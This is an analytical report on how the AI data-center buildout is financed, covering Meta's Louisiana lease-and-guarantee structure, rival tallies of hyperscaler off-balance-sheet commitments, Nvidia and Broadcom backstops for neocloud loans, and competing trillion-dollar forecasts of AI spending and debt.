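In a hypothetical example with rounder numbers, a vehicle borrows $25 billion at 5% and repays it in equal installments over 20 years, at about $2 billion a year. A technology company rents the campus for that amount. If the company signed a 20-year lease, it would record a liability of about $25 billion on the opening day, the same as the vehicle's debt. If it signed a four-year lease with no certainty of renewal, it would record only $7.1 billion.

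After four years, the vehicle still owes $21.7 billion. If the tenant has guaranteed that the campus will be worth at least that much, the cost of leaving depends on what the campus would sell for:

| Value of the campus after four years | Debt left | Tenant pays under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $21.7 billion | nothing |
| $15 billion | $21.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| $5 billion | $21.7 billion | $16.7 billion |

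The right to leave is valuable if the tenant wants to move for its own reasons while other companies still want the site. It is worth much less if demand for AI computing collapses, because the tenant would then want to leave when the campus had lost most of its value. Meta may be right that a payment is unlikely, but if one came due, it would probably be at a very bad time.

Meta still gets some benefit from the flexibility. Shaping Tomorrow points out that AI hardware lasts only four to six years, which gives companies a reason to prefer short leases. Meta's limit also caps its losses on the buildings.

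The accounting depends heavily on who controls the vehicle. A company has to report a vehicle's debt as its own if it controls the decisions that most affect the vehicle's finances and stands to share significantly in the gains or losses. Meta bears a lot of risk through the rent and the guarantee, so it can leave out the debt only if it doesn't control those decisions. Blue Owl's 80% stake supports Meta's case for leaving it out but isn't conclusive. Meta's role in construction and its position as the only tenant are evidence that it has control.

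The arrangement also makes Meta's free cash flow look better. If Meta had paid the $27 billion itself over three years, its capital expenditure would have been about $2.3 billion higher each quarter, and its shortfall in the third quarter of 2026 would have been roughly twice as large. Instead, Meta will pay rent for years after the campus opens.

Alphabet has provided $43.8 billion of what it calls "credit backstops" to data center vehicles, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A backstop is a promise by a stronger company to pay if a project's customers don't. In August, Nvidia agreed to a backstop of up to $105 billion for an Ohio campus. A company that provides a backstop may be covering for a tenant it doesn't control, whereas Meta will itself use the Louisiana campus it guarantees.

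### Four measurements

Four organizations have tried to add up the hyperscalers' commitments. The smallest total covers only leases, and the largest includes ordinary debt.

Moody's counted $969 billion of future data center rent at the five largest US hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Of that, $662 billion was for sites the companies hadn't yet begun using. This equaled 113% of their Moody's-adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion.

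The 113% figure is undiscounted rent as a share of debt. If the leases were similar to the 15-year example above, the companies would record about $460 billion when the sites opened, or 78% of their adjusted debt.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei counted equipment orders as well as leases. Yamada (2026) reported in *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, eight times as much as four years earlier. Oracle had $273.3 billion, more than 30 times its earlier level, and Meta had about $420 billion. Some of the figures are estimates.

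Nikkei compared the $1.65 trillion with $1.35 trillion of debt on the companies' books, but their bonds, loans and leases came to only about $700 billion in mid-2026. Nikkei most likely used total liabilities, which also include unpaid supplier bills, taxes due and services that customers have paid for but not yet received.

Meta's figures support this explanation. Its $420 billion of commitments was "nearly triple its recorded debt", so Nikkei must have put that debt at a little over $140 billion. At the end of March, Meta owed about $59 billion on bonds and loans, and its lease liabilities were probably less than $30 billion. Nikkei's debt figure must therefore include $50 billion or more of something else.

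The headline comparison therefore understates the commitments relative to borrowing. They were about 1.2 times the recorded figure Nikkei used, but more than twice what the companies owed on bonds, loans and leases. TechSpot added Nikkei's two figures and called the result $3 trillion of debt, which would count Amazon's unpaid bills for retail goods as part of an AI debt problem.

The US Federal Reserve published a larger total in November, covering the five hyperscalers and two chip companies, Broadcom and Nvidia. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed counted more than $1 trillion of leases that hadn't started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. The Fed cautioned that the amounts are undiscounted and not directly comparable with debt.

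Cape Fear Advisors, a small advisory firm, rebuilt the Fed's total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion:

| Type of commitment | Amount | Share of total | Largest reported items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that haven't started | $1.14 trillion | 36% | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | 61% | Alphabet, $707 billion; Nvidia, $279 billion |
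| Guarantees and backstops | $115 billion | 4% | Alphabet, $51 billion; Broadcom, $29 billion; Meta, $28 billion |

The much-discussed guarantees are a small part of the total, even though Cape Fear counted each at its maximum. Adding Nvidia's August backstop would raise their share to about 7%.

The Bank of England's figure, also from November, is just over $4 trillion. It covers debt the companies have already issued as well as leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as the usual five and SpaceX.

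### Why the totals differ

| Who compiled it | Total | Companies | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | $662 billion | Five largest US hyperscalers | End of 2025 | Data center leases that hadn't started |
| Nikkei | $1.65 trillion | The five | Latest accounts in July 2026 | Leases that hadn't started, and undelivered chips and servers |
| Federal Reserve | over $3 trillion | The five, Broadcom and Nvidia | Mid-2026 | Leases that hadn't started, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees |
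| Bank of England | just over $4 trillion | The five and SpaceX | Published in November 2026 | Similar commitments, plus debt |

The Bank of England's and the Fed's totals are much closer once recorded debt is added to the Fed's figure. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) put the seven companies' recorded debt at more than $800 billion in mid-2026, which brings the Fed's $3 trillion to nearly $4 trillion, close to the Bank of England's total. The match is partly coincidental, because one count includes SpaceX and the other includes two chipmakers.

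(Michael Barr, a Fed governor, described the debt figure differently. He expected it to pass $800 billion by the end of the year, according to Lichtenberg. The five hyperscalers' bonds and loans came to much less than that in June, so an $800 billion total for seven companies probably includes leases.)

Nikkei's and the Fed's totals are harder to reconcile. Leaving out Nvidia's supply contracts would reduce Cape Fear's $3.18 trillion to about $2.9 trillion, still far above Nikkei's $1.65 trillion. Broadcom accounts for some of the gap, and most of Nikkei's figures were three months older. The definition of a purchase commitment probably matters most. Nikkei focused on chips, servers and data centers, while Alphabet's $707 billion covers supplies, energy and content, the last of which has little to do with building data centers.

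The Fed's total for its wider group of companies may also include some spending twice. Suppose Microsoft orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, which orders $3 billion of parts to make them. Both contracts are binding, so the total rises by $13 billion, but Nvidia will pay for the parts with money from Microsoft. Nvidia's parts orders add to the burden only if a customer fails to pay or nobody has agreed to buy the chips.

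Barr called the Fed's figure a "potential maximum nominal value", meaning that it adds up, at face value, every payment the companies could owe, in some cases over decades. Neither it nor the other totals are forecasts of losses. A more useful number would be the present value of the payments, with the guarantees adjusted for how likely the companies are to have to pay on them. It would be well below $3 trillion, but outsiders can't calculate it precisely without the dates and terms of the contracts.

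### How much of it is really borrowing

A BIS paper, which does not necessarily reflect the institution's views, calls arrangements like the one in Louisiana "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like debt but are mostly outside the companies' balance sheets. The term fits Louisiana well because investors have lent money to build a campus for Meta and expect to be repaid from Meta's rent or its guarantee. If Meta had sold $27 billion of its own bonds and built the campus itself, its economic position would have been similar, apart from Blue Owl's share of the ownership and Meta's limited right to leave.

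The term doesn't fit an order for chips, because nobody has lent the buyer money and the buyer owes nothing if the supplier doesn't deliver. Purchase and supply contracts make up 61% of Cape Fear's total, so most of the $3 trillion isn't borrowing in the ordinary sense.

Many of these contracts cover spending that is already included in capital expenditure forecasts. Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027, for example, includes servers that companies have already ordered for that year. Adding all the purchase contracts to forecast capital expenditure would count many of the same servers twice.

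Developers use signed leases from large technology companies to get construction loans, according to Lichtenberg's account of the Fed report. So even before a lease starts, the developer has often borrowed against it, though the tenant isn't the borrower. The debt is smaller than the total rent because the developer borrows in stages and some of the rent pays for interest, maintenance and the landlord's profit.

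Defenders of the practice can also point out that while a leased data center is unfinished, the company's balance sheet leaves out both the rent it will owe and its right to use the building. Adding only the rent would ignore what the company gets in return.

The yearly cost looks manageable for the group. If the $1.14 trillion of leases that have not yet started ran for an average of 15 years, the rent would be about $76 billion a year, around a tenth of the operating cash flow that Goldman expected from the five hyperscalers in 2026. But the burden is uneven. Oracle's commitments of $273.3 billion, excluding its bonds, are about nine times its yearly EBITDA.

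This defense is convincing as long as customers want the capacity. If they don't, the right to use the building loses value while the rent stays the same.

### Whether the commitments are hidden

The companies disclose these commitments in the notes to their financial statements, and Yamada describes keeping them out of reported debt as legitimate under accounting rules. Nikkei's headline nevertheless called them "hidden debts", and TechSpot wrote that the companies were "hiding" them. Using public filings, Cape Fear came within about 4% of its own reading of the Fed's total, which would have been impossible if the companies had concealed much of it. Rating agencies read the notes too. Examples are S&P's treatment of Oracle and the lease figures Moody's published in February.

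Still, investors can learn little from a total in a footnote about what would make the company pay. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) describes growing use of debt structures that "mask real risk". The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank is also concerned that off-balance-sheet arrangements make it harder to judge whether companies could afford their future liabilities.

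The critics are right about this, but "hidden" is the wrong word, because investors can find out that Meta has guaranteed $28 billion. To judge the risk, they would also need to estimate what a very large campus in rural Louisiana would be worth without Meta as a tenant, and no filing can settle that in advance. Meta's balance sheet records the guarantee at zero, which is correct under the rules but gives investors little help in judging the risk.

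Barr also said that in a market panic, investors who find it "hard to know where risk resides" may sell the debt of every company that might be exposed, including some that are safe. Better disclosure of contract terms would reduce that problem even if it didn't change how much anyone owed.

### What commitments do in a downturn

Profitable companies can normally respond to lower income by building less, but commitments limit how much they can cut. The case that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can easily carry their debt relies partly on their ability to make such cuts, since capital expenditure takes up nearly all of their operating cash flow.

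Suppose a company brings in $100 billion a year and plans to spend all of it on data centers. If its income falls to $60 billion, it can cut its spending to $60 billion and avoid borrowing. But if it has already promised $80 billion of that spending to landlords and suppliers, it has to find another $20 billion by borrowing, selling shares or using savings. It would need that money at a time when investors were already worried about AI.

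The company could try to negotiate. A chipmaker might agree to deliver later to keep a large customer, and a tenant might find another company to take over a lease. Both would be harder in an industry-wide downturn, because the chipmaker would have its own bills to pay and few companies would want more data centers.

Guarantees could add to the strain. In a passage that Cape Fear quotes, the Fed warned that the largest technology companies might have to absorb losses from the weaker companies they support, and that their exposure could be "substantially larger than suggested by their on-balance-sheet liabilities". The BIS lists guarantees among the ways that trouble could spread, along with vehicles that can't refinance their loans when they come due. A hyperscaler might also rescue a vehicle it had no legal duty to support, because it needed the data center or wanted lenders to finance the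 next one.

The commitments are growing faster than recorded debt, as Barr noted in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Nikkei found that the five hyperscalers' commitments grew eightfold in four years, while Bloomberg found that their debt only doubled in five years.

Unstarted leases continued to grow faster than bonds and loans in 2026, although the evidence is rougher. They rose 51% to 72% in six months, from $662 billion at the end of 2025 by Moody's count to between $1.0 trillion and $1.14 trillion in mid-2026. Cape Fear gives both mid-2026 estimates, one from its reading of the Fed's chart and the other from its own reconstruction. These newer figures include Broadcom and Nvidia, so the true increase was probably somewhat smaller. The five companies' bonds and loans grew by about 40% over the same months.

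Recorded debt will rise as these data centers open, even if the companies sell no more bonds. If the $1.14 trillion of leases that have not yet started resembled the 15-year example, they would eventually add about $790 billion of lease liabilities. That is more than the five hyperscalers owed on all their bonds, loans and existing leases in mid-2026. *Building AI on credit*, by the BIS economist Eren (2026), found that long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements were paying for a rising share of AI investment.

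## The forecast of $11 trillion in spending and $7 trillion in debt

The $7 trillion forecast that The Next Web repeated in July comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centers. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), published on July 6, forecast about $11.1 trillion of AI capital spending from 2024 to 2029. It also forecast about $7.1 trillion of outstanding AI debt by 2029, up from hundreds of billions in 2024 and 2025.

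Data center builders and neoclouds, rather than Big Tech, would do much of the forecast borrowing. Neoclouds are smaller companies that buy AI chips, mostly with borrowed money, and rent them out. The five hyperscalers owed roughly $700 billion in mid-2026, including leases. JPMorgan Asset Management thinks large cloud companies could comfortably add $1.5 trillion, which would bring the total to $2.2 trillion, less than a third of the forecast debt. The hyperscalers could carry more by 2029 if their earnings keep growing, but other borrowers would probably still owe most of the $7.1 trillion.

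Other borrowers are already important. Goldman Sachs's credit team put the hyperscalers' direct share of AI-related supply (apparently new debt) in 2026 at only 40%, according to *8000亿资本开支不是顶？* (卜, 2026), a Chinese account of a Goldman report.

SemiAnalysis bases its forecast on chip shipments, which it tracks through suppliers, and on its forecasts of data center construction. The free part of the article doesn't include what share of the spending borrowers will fund with debt, how quickly they will repay it, or how much each kind of borrower will owe. The firm sells the models that contain its detailed forecasts, and only paying subscribers can read the last part of the article, which covers how Nvidia's guarantees affect its accounts.

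SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in a larger lending market, because it sells lenders data on chip rental prices, ratings of neoclouds, financial models and advice on specific deals. It has advised clients that provided tens of billions of dollars to neoclouds, so its description of how the loans work is probably more reliable than its total for 2029.

### How lenders size a loan against chips

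A neocloud needs money, a customer and a data center, and each is hard to get without the other two. Lenders want to see a customer's contract. The customer wants evidence that the neocloud can pay deposits on the equipment. That money comes from investors, who want to know that there is a customer and a lender. The data center's owner also wants to see a customer and a lender before it rents out space.

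Lenders usually look first at the customer's offtake contract, a long-term promise to pay for computing capacity, often whether or not the customer uses it. These contracts most commonly run five years. Lenders generally want the customer, or a company that guarantees its payments, to have an investment-grade rating.

They then calculate the debt service coverage ratio:

Yearly cash from the project ÷ yearly payments of interest and principal

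According to Nishball and colleagues, banks want a ratio of at least 1.3 on loans that Nvidia guarantees, which typically means lending 70% to 80% of the assets' value.

In an invented example, a neocloud buys $1 billion of chips, servers and networking gear to serve a hyperscaler that has signed a five-year contract. After electricity, rent and other running costs, the contract brings in $230 million a year. The most that the neocloud can owe its lender each year is

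$230 million ÷ 1.3 = $177 million

At an interest rate of 5.9%, five yearly payments of $177 million repay a loan of about $747 million. That is 75% of the equipment's cost, so the owners have to supply the other $253 million.

The lender is fairly well protected, because the project's cash could fall by 23% before the neocloud missed a payment. The owners are not well protected, because they keep $53 million a year after paying the lender, or $265 million over five years, which is barely more than they put in. Nearly all their profit depends on what the chips can earn after the contract ends.

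The lender also depends on the contract more than on the chips. After three years, the neocloud still owes $325 million. If the customer stopped paying then and no one replaced it, the lender would need to sell the equipment for about a third of its original price to recover its money. The March draft of a Brookings paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, compares these loans with aircraft leasing, in which lenders also rely on expensive equipment. But AI hardware has a shorter life than an airplane, and a better chip can make it obsolete.

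Lenders accept less protection on buildings when the tenant is financially strong enough. The notes for Meta's Louisiana campus equal about 90% of the project's value, and S&P put the coverage ratio at only 1.12, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026).

### Why CoreWeave pays two very different rates

CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, paid 5.9% on the fixed-rate part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with Meta. Its ordinary five-year bonds, which give investors no claim on particular chips or contracts, yielded about 10%, according to Nishball and colleagues.

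Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5%, so the loan cost CoreWeave only 0.9 percentage points more than Meta would have paid to borrow for the same period. SemiAnalysis attributes that difference to the risk that CoreWeave fails to build or run the project properly. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 4.1 points more than the loan, mainly because bondholders rely on CoreWeave's whole business. On $8.5 billion, that gap would come to almost $350 million a year in interest.

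This makes it hard for a neocloud to serve anyone except the largest customers. If it rents to many startups on short contracts, it may have to borrow at 10%. At that rate, the project in the example would support a loan of only $671 million, and the owners would have to put in $329 million, 30% more than before. In SemiAnalysis's own model, raising the cost of funding from 5.62% to 10% cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

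In July, SemiAnalysis knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year chip rentals, and some of those wanted up to the full price in advance. A startup that expects to raise more money in a year can't easily sign a five-year contract, even if it can afford the chips today.

### Nvidia's backstop

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has begun to guarantee neoclouds' income so that lenders will finance projects that lack a contract with a hyperscaler. Under a typical six-year backstop, Nvidia promises to buy a neocloud's computing time at agreed prices if the neocloud can't find customers who will pay more. In return, Nvidia gets a share of whatever customers pay above those prices.

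In SemiAnalysis's illustration, the guaranteed price for one of Nvidia's GB300 chips is $3.68 an hour in the first year and averages $2.36 over six years. The neocloud rents the chip to a customer for $6.75 an hour, which is $3.07 above the first-year guarantee. If Nvidia's share of the difference is 40%, Nvidia gets $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52 of the $6.75.

The table applies the same first-year terms to two lower rents.

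| Market rent per hour | Neocloud receives | Nvidia gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| $6.75 | $5.52 | gains $1.23 |
| $4.50 | $4.17 | gains $0.33 |
| $3.00 | $3.68 | loses $0.68 |

(The last row assumes that Nvidia can rent out the capacity it has bought at the market price. If nobody wants it, Nvidia loses the whole $3.68 unless it can use the chip itself.)

Lenders accept the arrangement because Nvidia is rated in the AA range. They size the loan as if the neocloud had no other customers and received only the guaranteed price. In that case, the neocloud's owners would earn a return of about zero or slightly less, but the lender would still be paid. SemiAnalysis expects the first of these loans to cost between the 5.9% on a loan with a hyperscaler's contract and the 10% on unsecured bonds.

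The neocloud gives up a lot of its return for this protection. In SemiAnalysis's model, renting on one-year contracts earns 25.4% a year with the backstop and 40.7% without it. But a company that can't get a loan without the backstop is unlikely to earn the higher return.

Besides a share of the rent, the program can give Nvidia new large buyers, which it wants because hyperscalers are designing their own AI chips. A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing up front. AMD, a rival chipmaker, started offering similar support in 2025, promising to rent back capacity that its customers couldn't sell.

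The first public deals were in Asia and Australia. SharonAI, an Australian neocloud, disclosed a backstop worth $4.88 billion for up to 40,000 chips, which works out to about $2.30 per chip per hour over six years. Firmus, another neocloud, announced a much larger project in Batam, Indonesia, on June 29. It expects $25 billion to $30 billion of revenue from the project over six years.

SemiAnalysis calls Nvidia the "Central Bank of AI" because it backs loans that others won't make alone. But Nvidia is a weaker backstop than a central bank because it can't create money in a crisis. It would have to pay on its guarantees out of its own funds, probably just as its chip sales were falling.

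### Larger deals since July

Besides the Ohio backstop of up to $105 billion, Nvidia announced a partnership in August with six large financial institutions, including the investment firm Blackstone. The partners aim to mobilize more than $500 billion for the AI industry, partly to help customers buy Nvidia's chips, according to 李's Chinese financial news report, *博通联手黑石筹资600亿美元，为Anthropic等AI公司铺路算力*.

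Broadcom, which designs AI chips with large customers, gave a different kind of guarantee in October. Three banks and Blackstone agreed to lend $63 billion to a special purpose vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking gear and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom promised to support the equipment's value up to the amount of the first-lien debt, which is repaid first if the vehicle fails, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Unlike Nvidia's backstop, which protects the rent, this guarantee protects lenders if the chips are worth too little to repay that debt.

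Blackstone is providing second-lien debt, which the vehicle repays only after it has repaid the first-lien lenders. 李 reported an earlier version of the plan that had $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt, including $9 billion from Blackstone's own funds. If the final deal kept similar proportions, Broadcom's guarantee covers roughly $44 billion.

A single deal of this size is evidence that lenders will finance chips on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence that they have learned to judge the chips and their users themselves, because most of the money still depends on a guarantee from the chipmaker. Meanwhile, investors became less willing to take on the credit risk of neoclouds themselves. Recent bonds from CoreWeave and similar companies were falling in price in October, according to Wallstreetcn.

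### What could hold the lending back

Nishball and colleagues list several obstacles to their forecast, and the most serious is that hyperscalers can't guarantee trillions of dollars of other companies' projects. If lenders keep insisting on a hyperscaler's contract, lending will stop growing when the hyperscalers can't sign any more.

The loan example shows how quickly that could happen. Over five years, the customer's contract provides $1.15 billion of cash after running costs to support a loan of $747 million, or about $1.54 for each dollar borrowed. Suppose other borrowers had to raise the $4.9 trillion that remains of the $7.1 trillion after the hyperscalers' $2.2 trillion, and raised it all through loans like this one. Customers would then have to promise about $7.5 trillion, plus enough to cover running costs. That is more than double the $3 trillion of commitments that the Federal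 Reserve counted in mid-2026. This is only a rough illustration, because loans on buildings last longer and need a smaller cushion.

Rating agencies would object long before then. In September, S&P warned that even investment-grade companies can't keep adding debt, leases and power contracts without limit, according to Wallstreetcn. S&P could downgrade Microsoft from AAA if its debt and similar commitments reached about one year of EBITDA, while the limit for Oracle, which has a much lower rating, is 4.5 years. Amazon's rating could come under pressure around 2027 if its earnings don't improve or its spending doesn't slow.

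SemiAnalysis also points out that most banks don't know this business well. Neoclouds and their customers negotiate rental prices privately, and lenders have no active market for insuring against a fall in those prices. A mortgage lender can look up what similar houses sold for last month, but a bank lending against chips has few such records and no long history of defaults to study. This gap is real, though SemiAnalysis sells products meant to fill it.

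Besides money, a neocloud needs a data center, and it can have trouble finding one even with a guarantee from Nvidia. Nvidia has started to guarantee some data center leases too.

### Rival forecasts

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is the easiest to check because it starts with the cost of one campus. A 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, made up of $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. A gigawatt, which is 1,000 megawatts, therefore costs about $41 billion and uses as much electricity as roughly 850,000 American homes. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh multiplied that cost by the capacity that developers had announced or planned:

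200 gigawatts × $41 billion = $8.2 trillion

The September version for Brookings raised the total to $10.3 trillion over 2025 to 2032. Its forecast has developers completing 183 gigawatts by the end of 2032 and another 118 later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 would cost about $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion presumably comes from early spending on the later projects and from rising costs. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that costs rise about 4% a year, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*, a Chinese summary of a podcast interview.

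An October version of the forecast lowered the total to nearly $9 trillion, even though it had slightly more capacity opening by 2032 (188 gigawatts). EconoTimes noted that neither version explains the change. The two versions may treat projects that open after 2032 differently. The total changed by more than $1 trillion within weeks, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

All three versions depend on plans, many of which may never be carried out. Only 36 gigawatts of capacity were under construction in the United States in March. The September version partly accounts for this risk by counting just half of the planned capacity that has no completion date.

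Emmanuel Roman, the chief executive of Pimco, expects AI to need about $10 trillion of financing over the next five years. He gave the estimate at a conference in Hong Kong on November 3 and warned that the amount would eventually become excessive, according to TMTPost's *PIMCO首席执行官：与AI相关的融资规模未来五年可能增至约10万亿美元，达到过度水平* (2026). Caixin's *华尔街资管巨头：AI融资或走向过量* (2026) described the total as new financing worldwide. That total may include share sales as well as debt, so it doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's $7.1 trillion. At the same event, Roman called AI financing deals attractive and said Pimco had more coming, according to AsiaOne's *Big-ticket tech deals need to keep pace with AI boom* (2026). Pimco already owns some of the debt for Meta's Louisiana campus.

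Goldman Sachs's forecasts have risen quickly. In July, it expected $7.6 trillion of AI spending worldwide from 2026 to 2031, with annual spending reaching $1.64 trillion in 2031, according to TMTPost's *高盛：AI投资重心迈向实体产业，未来6年资本开支或达7.6万亿美元*. By December, it expected $2.01 trillion in 2028 alone, according to TMTPost's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元*. That is more than 20% above the July figure for 2031, though the two reports may define AI spending differently.

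The table adds JPMorgan's forecast, reported by 金融界; an estimate from a commentary published by the IMF (2026); and an S&P estimate from EconoTimes' *S&P Has Not Estimated Additional Hyperscaler AI Debt Exposure* (2026). Morgan Stanley's estimate comes from Van Nieuwerburgh's paper.

| Forecaster | Amount | Period | Region | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | $11.1 trillion | 2024–2029 | Apparently worldwide | Spending on chips, other equipment and data centers |
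| SemiAnalysis | $7.1 trillion | Amount owed by 2029 | Apparently worldwide | AI debt of all borrowers |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September | $10.3 trillion | 2025–2032 | United States | Spending on data centers, power and computing equipment |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October | nearly $9 trillion | Through 2032 | United States | Similar |
| Roman, of Pimco | about $10 trillion | Next five years | Worldwide | Money raised for AI |
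| Goldman Sachs, July | $7.6 trillion | 2026–2031 | Worldwide | Spending on computing, data centers and power |
| Goldman Sachs, December | $4.2 trillion | 2026–2028 | Worldwide | Spending on AI infrastructure |
| JPMorgan | $5.5 trillion | Through 2030 | Worldwide | Spending on AI infrastructure |
| IMF commentary | $6.7 trillion | Through 2030 | Worldwide | Spending on data centers |
| S&P | over $7 trillion | 2025–2030 | Six US companies | Spending on data centers and other AI assets |
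| Morgan Stanley | $2.9 trillion | 2025–2028 | Hyperscalers' needs | Spending on added computing capacity |

S&P forecasts that six companies will spend $7 trillion through 2030. This is separate from SemiAnalysis's $7 trillion, which is a forecast of debt. Spending forecasts differ so widely that S&P expects more from these six companies than JPMorgan expects from the whole world.

SemiAnalysis's spending forecast is the highest for its period. If the world spent $1 trillion on AI in 2024 and 2025 combined, which is probably an overestimate, Goldman's December forecasts would bring the total to $5.2 trillion by the end of 2028. Reaching $11.1 trillion would then take another $5.9 trillion in 2029 alone.

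*Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts Goldman's broader measure of AI investment at $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027. On that measure, 2028 and 2029 would have to average $3.6 trillion a year to reach SemiAnalysis's total. SemiAnalysis expects well over $2 trillion in 2028, so much of its total probably falls in the last year or two of the forecast, the hardest part to predict.

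### How large $7 trillion would be

SemiAnalysis compares its $7.1 trillion debt forecast with the US market for mortgage-backed debt, which is just over $13 trillion, and predicts that AI debt will become the second-largest asset-backed market. The size comparison is useful for scale, since the forecast is about 55% of the mortgage-backed market. The ranking is less exact because hyperscalers' ordinary bonds aren't backed by particular assets and some of the AI debt will finance projects outside the United States.

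Roman put the US bond market at about $12 trillion, which must mean corporate bonds, because the Treasury alone owes far more. AI debt of $7.1 trillion would equal about 59% of that market, or 83% of the $8.6 trillion investment-grade market of late 2025. But bond funds wouldn't have to buy all of the debt. Banks and private lenders already hold many of these loans, and the bond and mortgage markets will have grown by 2029.

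The speed of the increase is more worrying than its size. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that borrowers have already issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through leases, joint ventures and similar structures, according to 许. Adding the hyperscalers' own bonds and loans brings the total to perhaps $1.9 trillion in late 2026. To reach $7.1 trillion three years later, borrowers would have to add about $1.7 trillion a year, net of repayments. By October, the Federal Reserve had counted $680 billion of new AI-related debt, excluding some private loans.

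### Which assumptions matter most

The debt total depends heavily on the share of spending that companies fund with debt. SemiAnalysis's debt total is 64% of its spending total. Goldman expects new debt to equal about 35% of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2027, and Morgan Stanley expected debt to cover 40% of the $2.9 trillion it forecast for the hyperscalers' expansion. The next table applies each share to three of the spending forecasts.

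| Spending forecast | 35% debt | 40% debt | 64% debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, $5.5 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, $7.6 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $3.0 trillion | $4.9 trillion |
| SemiAnalysis, $11.1 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $7.1 trillion |

Only the highest spending combined with the highest share of debt gives $7 trillion. Companies would also have to borrow more than 64% of what they spend, because some of the debt would be repaid before 2029. The neocloud's five-year chip loan in the example is more than half repaid after three years, so much of the money borrowed in 2026 won't be outstanding in 2029. Lenders would have to fund close to 70% or 80% of all AI spending. Neoclouds borrow that way, but Microsoft and Alphabet don't. A total of $3 trillion to $5 trillion looks more plausible. The venture capitalist Tunguz,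 in *the 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave*, arrived at a figure in the middle of that range, though Tunguz admits to having a naive view of the bond market.

Spending could still exceed most forecasts, as it has before. AI companies' capital expenditure plans rose by 131% between May 2025 and May 2026, according to AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending*. But in its December forecast for 2028, Goldman assumes 57 gigawatts of new capacity and considers only about 35 of them relatively low-risk. The rest depends on projects that haven't broken ground. If developers built only the lower-risk capacity at the same average cost per gigawatt, spending that year would be about $1.2 trillion instead of $2 trillion.

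Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, said in November that the rising cost of capital and some investors' skepticism would slow construction but not reverse it. But Van Nieuwerburgh doubts that higher interest rates will deter much building, because the companies are "so gung-ho to build these things" (Brown, 2026, *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*).

The loan example suggests that rents matter more than interest rates. Raising the rate from 5.9% to 10% reduces the amount a lender will provide by about 10%. If lower rents cut the project's cash after running costs by 30%, the loan shrinks by 30% too. A much smaller percentage fall in rent would be enough to cause this, because electricity and other running costs stay much the same.

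## Whether AI revenue can repay the investment

Even if AI revenue falls short, most of the hyperscalers could repay their bonds with income from advertising, online shopping and office software, though they would still owe money for buildings and chips that hadn't earned back their cost. Oracle and the neoclouds would have more trouble repaying their debt because they have much less other income.

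### What $750 billion has to earn

Goldman Sachs expected the five companies to spend $750 billion in 2026. Suppose $500 billion of that buys chips, servers and networking gear and $250 billion pays for buildings and power, roughly the split in Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of what an AI campus costs. Suppose also that the equipment lasts five years, the buildings last 20, and investors need to earn 8% a year. That is more than Amazon's bonds pay, because much of the money comes from shareholders, who take more risk and expect a higher return.

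The level yearly payment that returns the cost, with interest, over n years at a rate r is

Cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Equipment: $500 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) = $125 billion a year

Buildings: $250 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻²⁰) = $25 billion a year

One year's spending therefore has to bring in about $151 billion of cash annually (the two figures are rounded down). The next table shows how this amount changes with different equipment lives and costs of capital.

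| Life of the equipment | 5% cost of capital | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $204 billion | $219 billion | $242 billion |
| 5 years | $136 billion | $151 billion | $172 billion |
| 6 years | $119 billion | $134 billion | $155 billion |

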